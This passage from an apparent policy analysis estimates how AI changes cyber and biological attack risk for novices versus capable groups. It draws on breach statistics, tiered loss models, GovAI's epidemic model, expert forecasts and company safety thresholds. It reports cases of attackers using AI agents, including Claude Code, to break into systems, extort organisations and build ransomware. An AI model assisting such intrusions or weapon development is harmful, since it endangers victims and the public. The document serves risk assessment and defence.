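| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks known to affect over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
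| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's and more than nine times April's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, or about 3.4 a day.

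Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of the attacks used AI tools, but the regulator's figures do not separate those attacks from the rest, so they cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. The figures also count reports rather than attacks. If a contractor loses its clients' data, the contractor and each client may all report it, so one breach could add many reports. Reports may also have risen because companies that heard about other breaches looked harder for their own.

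### Attempts, success and harm

Attempts have almost certainly risen. Data from Britain, the United States and Japan all suggest this, and attacks have become easier to attempt. It is less clear that more people are attacking. The fivefold rise in Japan between September and October probably came from existing criminals attacking more targets, or from a few of them exploiting a weakness that many companies there shared, rather than from a fivefold increase in people willing to commit cybercrime. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

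Successful attacks have probably risen as well, since the Japanese reports concern leaks that happened or may have happened. But that doesn't mean each attempt is more likely to succeed. Suppose a hypothetical criminal used to attack 50 companies a month and break into 2 percent of them, and now uses an AI agent to attack 5,000 a month and break into 0.5 percent. Successes rise from one a month to 25, although the chance per attempt has fallen by three quarters. Breach reports alone are not enough to tell whether attackers have become more skilled or are just making more attempts.

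The evidence is mixed. CyberScoop reports that at a hacker conference in November, an analyst from the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the victim and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes, which most novices would be unable to do alone. But the NCSC says the new tools make a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect, at least until somebody builds a stealthier version.

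The largest leaks made up a larger share of Japanese reports in early October than in the months before. From April to September, 19 of the 1,151 reports with a known number of victims (1.7 percent) concerned more than a million people. In early October, 22 of 633 did (3.5 percent). Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the reports were independent, but several reports can describe the same breach, so a few very large breaches could account for the difference. The evidence for a rise in total harm is therefore better than the evidence for a rise in harm per attack.

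Data on software flaws are ambiguous for a different reason. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws during the year, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. Because the total has more than doubled, a steady share means that the number of exploited flaws has also increased, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

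Attackers also don't need new flaws, because they can use one old flaw against thousands of victims. The NCSC says the recent attacks relied on known weaknesses. Attacks can therefore increase even if the number of exploited flaws stays the same. This may explain why Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws, three weeks before the NCSC announced a marked rise in attacks.

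Other measures also suggest that defenders gained first. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By the end of September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation too. The pace matters because defenders need time to install fixes, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

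### Criminals with limited skills

None of these national figures separate amateurs from professionals. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the new frameworks. Individual campaigns are more informative about low-resource actors.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers mostly got in through weak passwords on devices exposed to the internet. They usually failed against well-defended systems and moved on to easier ones. AI let them work at the scale of a larger team, but without an expert's ability to break into difficult targets.

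Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. It also described a seller who seemed to need Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for it, so people can buy AI-made tools without using AI themselves.

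Making a tool is still different from doing harm with it. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man with no technical training of using chatbots to create ransomware, but no victim came to light. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found a similar gap between the quantity of published attack code and its usefulness. By mid-August VulnCheck had reviewed 87 percent as many published exploits and analyses as in all of 2025. But fakes had become common, and VulnCheck usually rejected submissions because they contained no working attack. An amateur might waste days on such material, much as novices in the laboratory acted on bad recommendations.

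These cases are strong evidence that AI lets some people with limited skills attack at a scale they could not otherwise manage. They are weaker evidence of how many such people there are, because companies choose which campaigns to publicise, and a competent attacker may leave too few traces for anyone to describe the attack.

Criminals had access to good chatbots for years before the NCSC reported the rise of autumn 2026, which it linked to software that carries out attacks by itself. This timing suggests that advice mattered less than automation, though more capable models and cheaper access arrived at the same time. If the same is true in biology, a laboratory trial of people using chatbots would reveal little about the effect of machines that can do the work themselves.

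### From theft to mass killing

Cybercrime data mostly shows how AI affects people who already want to attack. Many people are motivated by money, but very few want to kill on a mass scale. If a tool multiplied the number of data thefts by five, it could do so because thousands of thieves were ready to use it. Even if the general public had the same tool, the increase in thefts would not show how many people want to kill a million others.

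Thieves can also pick poorly secured targets from among millions. They lose little when an attempt fails, and many work from countries where they are unlikely to be arrested. Someone preparing a biological attack would have to make one difficult project work, buying materials and risking illness or discovery. Much of AI's success in cybercrime comes from attackers being able to retry quickly and with little to lose, which most physical work doesn't allow.

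Defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks also differ. The NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. A company can install a fix overnight, but a country needs months to develop and distribute a vaccine. If an attacker did get through every stage with a contagious pathogen, the harm could not be reversed in the way that computer systems can be restored from a backup.

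The desire for profit also limits the harm thieves want to do. They need victims who can pay, and killing people attracts more police attention without bringing in more money. Deaths from cyberattacks have been rare, but in 2024 criminals attacked a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. Someone who wanted to kill people would choose different targets, so the small number of deaths partly reflects what criminals want rather than what they could do.

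## Which attackers account for most of the expected harm

AI could make low-resource attackers a larger source of expected harm than better-equipped ones, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose novices make 10,000 attempts a year to start a deadly epidemic, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, while two capable groups each make one attempt a year with a 1 percent chance. If every success kills a million people, the expected deaths per year are 10,000 from the novices and 20,000 from the groups. If AI then multiplies the novices' chance of success by ten and the groups' chance by two, expected deaths rise to 100,000 from the novices and 40,000 from the groups.

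| | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Expected deaths a year | Chance of success with AI | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Capable groups | 2 | 1% | 20,000 | 2% | 40,000 |

Without AI, the novices' expected toll is half that of the groups, so the novices overtake the groups if AI multiplies their chance of success by more than twice the factor it does for the groups.

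The reversal also depends on how deadly the novices' attacks are. If each successful attack killed only 10,000 people, novices with AI would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, a fortieth of the groups' total. To cause more expected deaths than the groups, novices would have to kill more than 400,000 people per successful attack. A contagious pathogen might kill that many no matter who released it, but a bomb or a poison would not.

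The numbers of attempts are also unrealistic. At the top of the likely range for q, one in a million a year, 10,000 attempts would require 10 billion people able to try, more than are alive. Two attempts a year by capable groups is also high, since START lists only 28 biological attacks or attempts by anyone in 35 years. Suppose instead that 200 million people could try, which at the same q gives 200 attempts a year, and that a capable group tries once a decade. With the same chances of success, AI would raise expected deaths a year from 200 to 2,000 for novices and from 1,000 to 2,000 for capable groups. A small change in any input would then make one total larger than the other.

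### Five tiers of cyberattackers

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues made this comparison with figures for every tier. They start from an estimated $500 billion or so a year in losses without AI, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to those losses if anyone could use it as an online service.

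| Tier and typical attacks | Losses without AI | Extra attacks due to AI | Success rate: existing attacks | Success rate: extra attacks | Added losses | Share of added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Phishing, simple malware | $120bn | 15–20% | 10% | 12% | $26.4bn | 39% |
| 2: Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140bn | 10–15% | 17–20% | 20–30% | $23.3bn | 34% |
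| 3: Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150bn | 10% | 50% | 60% | $18.0bn | 27% |
| 4: Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60bn | 5% | 10–20% | 1% | $0.2bn | 0.3% |
| 5: Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30bn | 2% | 10% | 0.1–0.2% | $0.01bn | Under 0.1% |

Under the model's assumptions, most of the extra attacks in the top two tiers fail because they come from less skilled people whom AI has encouraged to try something difficult. The states and elite groups already in those tiers are assumed to gain almost nothing from AI.

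In this model, the two lowest tiers of attackers account for 73 percent of the losses that AI adds. They cause 52 percent of losses without AI, and the added losses raise their share of the total only to about 55 percent.

Even the 73 percent figure is mostly an assumption. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for ten kinds of attack so that losses would total $500 billion, and they warn that the lowest tiers dominate because of that choice. They also assumed that AI adds proportionally more attacks in those tiers.

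| Change to the model | Added losses | Share from the two lowest tiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67.9bn | 73% |
| In tiers 1 to 3, existing attacks also succeed as often as the extra ones | $164bn | 71% |
| Extra attacks in tier 3 succeed 8.4% of the time | $52bn | 95% |
| Defensive AI prevents three quarters of the added losses in tiers 1 and 2 | $31bn | 40% |
| Only vetted users have access | $0.3bn | 45% |

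Anterola and colleagues' main estimate of 60 percent comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Their alternative estimate of 8.4 percent comes from multiplying the estimated chances of success at the separate steps of a similar attack. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference.

Defence matters more for the ranking. The main calculation leaves out defensive AI, although Anterola and colleagues think it is most mature against phishing and other common attacks, which cause most of the harm in the model. If defensive AI prevented more than about 63 percent of the added losses in the two lowest tiers, those tiers would no longer account for most of the total.

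Vetting customers also changes each tier's share of the harm. Under the model's assumptions, vetting cuts the added losses from the lowest tier by 99.9 percent but those from the highest by only 91 percent, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. Tier 3 then accounts for just over half of the small remaining total. Whether weak attackers cause most of the harm can therefore depend on how a company releases its AI model, though nobody has measured how well vetting works against each tier.

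Anterola and colleagues note that if AI agents can run attacks by themselves, one person could launch orders of magnitude more attacks, and the number of attempts would depend more on the software than on the number of attackers. A criminal organisation that could pay for thousands of agents might then make more attempts than a large crowd of amateurs with one agent each.

These losses are also a poor guide to catastrophes. In the model, a successful phishing attack causes $10,000 in losses, and there are 8 million of them a year without AI. A successful attack on a whole country causes $10 billion in losses, and there is about one a year. Only tier 5 attacks cause more than $1 billion in losses on average, so someone worried about disasters on that scale would mostly ignore the tiers that account for most of the total.

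### Uplift for weak and strong attackers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI raises the losses from nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage.

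With the AI of October 2025, phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional rise in expected losses, because AI can collect information about victims and write personalised messages. AI raised losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but its benefit to attackers did not steadily rise or fall with their skill. This gives little support to Anterola and colleagues' assumption that the added attacks decrease from each tier to the next.

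Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. An optional tool is unlikely to make skilled attackers less dangerous, and the fall is partly an artefact of how Murray and colleagues obtained the estimates. They consulted nine human experts about only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, they used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

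The estimates without AI often included a small chance of very large losses, which raises the average. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges, so the average could fall even when they expected AI to change little. They also predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled spies. In the scenario both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The method may therefore understate uplift, and nobody knows whether it does so equally for weak and strong attackers.

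Murray and colleagues also left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That was a sensible way to limit the work, but the argument about weak attackers is that AI will make some of these combinations realistic, and the study cannot show how much harm they would add.

The ransomware scenarios give a partial test, because they compare similar criminals attacking small and large companies. In them, AI increased the number of criminals attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. Amazon reported a similar pattern in a firewall campaign, where AI helped mainly with easy targets. But for sabotage of infrastructure by more skilled attackers, the model predicted that much better AI would mainly draw more of them towards large facilities. Murray and colleagues call all their results illustrative, and the systems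 they assessed are now more than a year old.

### Effort and determination

Clymer and colleagues model only novices, but they show why the willingness to persist matters. Their formula for the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time novices spend. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries, so it replaces P in the simpler formula.

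The model holds *a* fixed, so nobody starts an attempt just because AI has made it look feasible. This leaves out growth in the number of attackers, which the argument about weak attackers depends on. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious values to compensate.

GovAI supplies rough numbers for persistence. Its model of biological attacks by lone individuals and very small groups assumes that, of those who put in a month of work, 32 percent would continue for three months, 16 percent for six, 8 percent for a year and 4 percent for two years. For 1,000 people who put in a month, this gives:

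| Work needed | Casual attackers still trying | Determined attackers still trying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 960 | 40 |
| 3 months | 280 | 40 |
| 6 months | 120 | 40 |
| 12 months | 40 | 40 |
| 24 months | 0 | 40 |

"Determined" here means willing to work for at least two years. Safeguards that lengthened a project from one month to six would stop 840 of the 960 casual attackers and none of the 40 determined ones. Determined attackers would then make up 25 percent of those still trying, up from 4 percent. The real difference is probably larger, because people who would persist for years may also be more careful and better at learning from mistakes.

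A delay deters a smaller share of people when a project is already long. Adding three months to a three-month project halves the number who finish, but adding three months to a year-long project reduces it by only about a fifth. AI that cut a year's work to three months would quadruple the number who finish. GovAI concludes that AI would raise novices' overall success rate by much only if it helped people who give up after three to six months, since most novices are in that group.

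These percentages are uncertain. GovAI estimates that between 2 and 30 percent would last a year. Past terrorist and criminal plots suggest 5 to 45 percent, while the experts and forecasters GovAI consulted thought about 5 percent. The plots probably overstate persistence, because people who quietly gave up seldom appear in the records. GovAI also looked at how long people keep to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, which is less direct evidence about attackers but covers many more people.

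### A model of lone attackers and epidemics

Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate the expected harm from biological attacks. They can use recorded breaches to correct a bad estimate for cyberattacks, but for sophisticated biological attacks they have almost no recent attempts to count, no observed success rate, and only hypothetical death tolls.

GovAI attempts an estimate anyway, for attacks by one to five people with no organisation directing them. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people. In its hypothetical scenario, an AI system enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a controlled trial, and helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

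| | Biologists with PhDs and laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of trying, without AI | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| Yearly chance of trying, with AI | 0.3 in a million | 0.06 in a million | 0.02 in a million |
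| Share of the risk, without AI | 70% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of the risk, with AI | 18% | 63% | 19% |

GovAI does not give the shares in the last two rows, but multiplying its central estimates gives them approximately. Those estimates also include a 67 percent chance for the biologists, and a 33 percent chance for everyone else, of getting past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection. Without AI, a small number of specialists account for most of the risk, but with AI, about four fifths of it comes from people without specialist training.

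The main reason is that AI makes the graduates 11 times as likely to be able to produce the virus, but the specialists only twice as likely. GovAI also assumes that AI doubles the chance that non-specialists try, but without that assumption they would still account for about 70 percent of the risk.

The specialists' large share of the risk before AI also depends on assuming that they are ten times as likely as other graduates to attempt an attack. Amodei's picture of the restrained professional suggests they are less likely to. If the two groups were equally likely to try, non-specialists would already account for about four fifths of the risk without AI. AI would then increase the total risk much more than it changed each group's share.

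Overall, GovAI estimates that AI would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk would rise only about sevenfold because the newcomers are less likely to try. Eleven outside reviewers gave similar median estimates of the chance, 0.1 percent rising to 0.6 percent. GovAI's 90 percent range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so under its model the risk could be modest or very serious.

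The novices in the Boston laboratory trial showed no gain close to the 10 percentage points that the scenario requires, although that trial used chatbots from mid-2025. The estimates with AI therefore assume that AI can provide a gain of that size, and a new trial would be needed to show whether current systems can.

GovAI's model focuses on lone attackers, partly because they are among the least capable attackers today, so AI could help them the most. The model can support the claim that AI shifts the risk among lone attackers towards novices, but it cannot show that lone attackers are more dangerous than organisations, because it excludes states and larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo.

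### Expert forecasts

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the total risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent per year, and at 1.5 percent if language models acquired several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

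Part of that condition may already be met. Anterola and colleagues report that a leading model scored about 52 percent on a test of practical virology in April 2026, compared with about 22 percent for experts.

The institute later used the Boston laboratory trial to see whether evidence would change people's minds. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The virologists overestimated the novices most. Their median prediction was that 30 percent would finish the main tasks without chatbots and 40 percent with them, but the true figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent.

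Survey respondents also estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. After learning the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

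A small drop is reasonable, since one trial of 2025 chatbots is weak evidence about the AI of 2028. The drop may also be small because many forecasters never expected novices to cause most of the outbreaks. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks by states and organisations, and the forecasters did not divide the risk among them.

Their answers to hypothetical questions give a clue about that division. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median forecast of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Suppose novices account for x percentage points of the original 0.3, and that their contribution rises fivefold while everything else stays the same. Then

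(0.3 − x) + 5x = 0.7

which gives x = 0.1. Novices would account for a third of the risk at first and about 70 percent after the rise. The same split predicts a risk of 1.2 percent if half the novices succeeded, ten times as many as originally, and the forecasters' median for that case was 1.3 percent.

This calculation treats medians as though one consistent person had given them, and its main assumption could be wrong in either direction. If success in a laboratory trial only partly carries over to real attacks, novices must account for more of the original risk to produce the same rise. If forecasters took a good result as a sign that AI would help experts too, novices account for less of it. Still, the calculation suggests that informed people think novices account for less than half of the current risk but could account for most of the risk if AI gave them laboratory skills.

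A comparison with GovAI's model roughly supports the same conclusion. The model's estimates of 0.1 to 0.15 percent for lone attackers are a third to a half of the 0.3 percent the experts gave for all human causes. However, the lone attackers include specialists, and the two sources are not independent because GovAI drew on the institute's 2025 survey.

The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if they repeated it in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected, so these predictions may be too low. But laboratory work may improve more slowly than benchmark scores, and finding out would require another trial.

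### The attackers in company policies

AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Three leading developers describe the attackers they have in mind for biological and chemical weapons.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Before May 2026, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert support; since then, a model that could replace world-leading specialists |
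| OpenAI | Novices making known biological or chemical threats | Experts developing highly dangerous new threats, or a model that completes the engineering without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Low- to medium-resourced actors causing severe harm; the 2026 version adds a level for significant harm | No comparable threshold |

Weak attackers are the main concern at the lower thresholds. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, calls for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of "individual users or small teams causing catastrophic harm". OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. A new model can therefore count as dangerous even if it adds nothing to what older chatbots provide. This makes the test stricter than that of Clymer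 and colleagues, who compare against a world where only the particular assistant is missing.

The companies may focus on novices without expecting them to cause most of the harm. A threshold marks the point at which a model could make an important difference, and novices have the most to gain from expert advice. Companies can also do more to stop a novice than to stop a state, which could train its own model. Anterola and colleagues classify state weapons programmes as outside the scope of even OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper thresholds.

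Those upper thresholds reflect a different worry, that skilled people with AI could do much more damage than anyone has done before. Anthropic's April 2026 wording referred to harm far beyond that of Covid-19. In the formula, the lower thresholds mostly concern a rise in novices' chance of success, and the upper ones concern a rise in the harm a successful attack could do. A company that considered only the number of attackers would miss the danger of more harmful attacks.

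In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its upper threshold in version 3.3 of the policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold now applies to a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. The new wording depends less on who the attacker is. If a model could do the specialists' work for anyone who asked, scientific skill would no longer separate the tiers, though attackers would still differ in money, access to equipment and willingness to kill.
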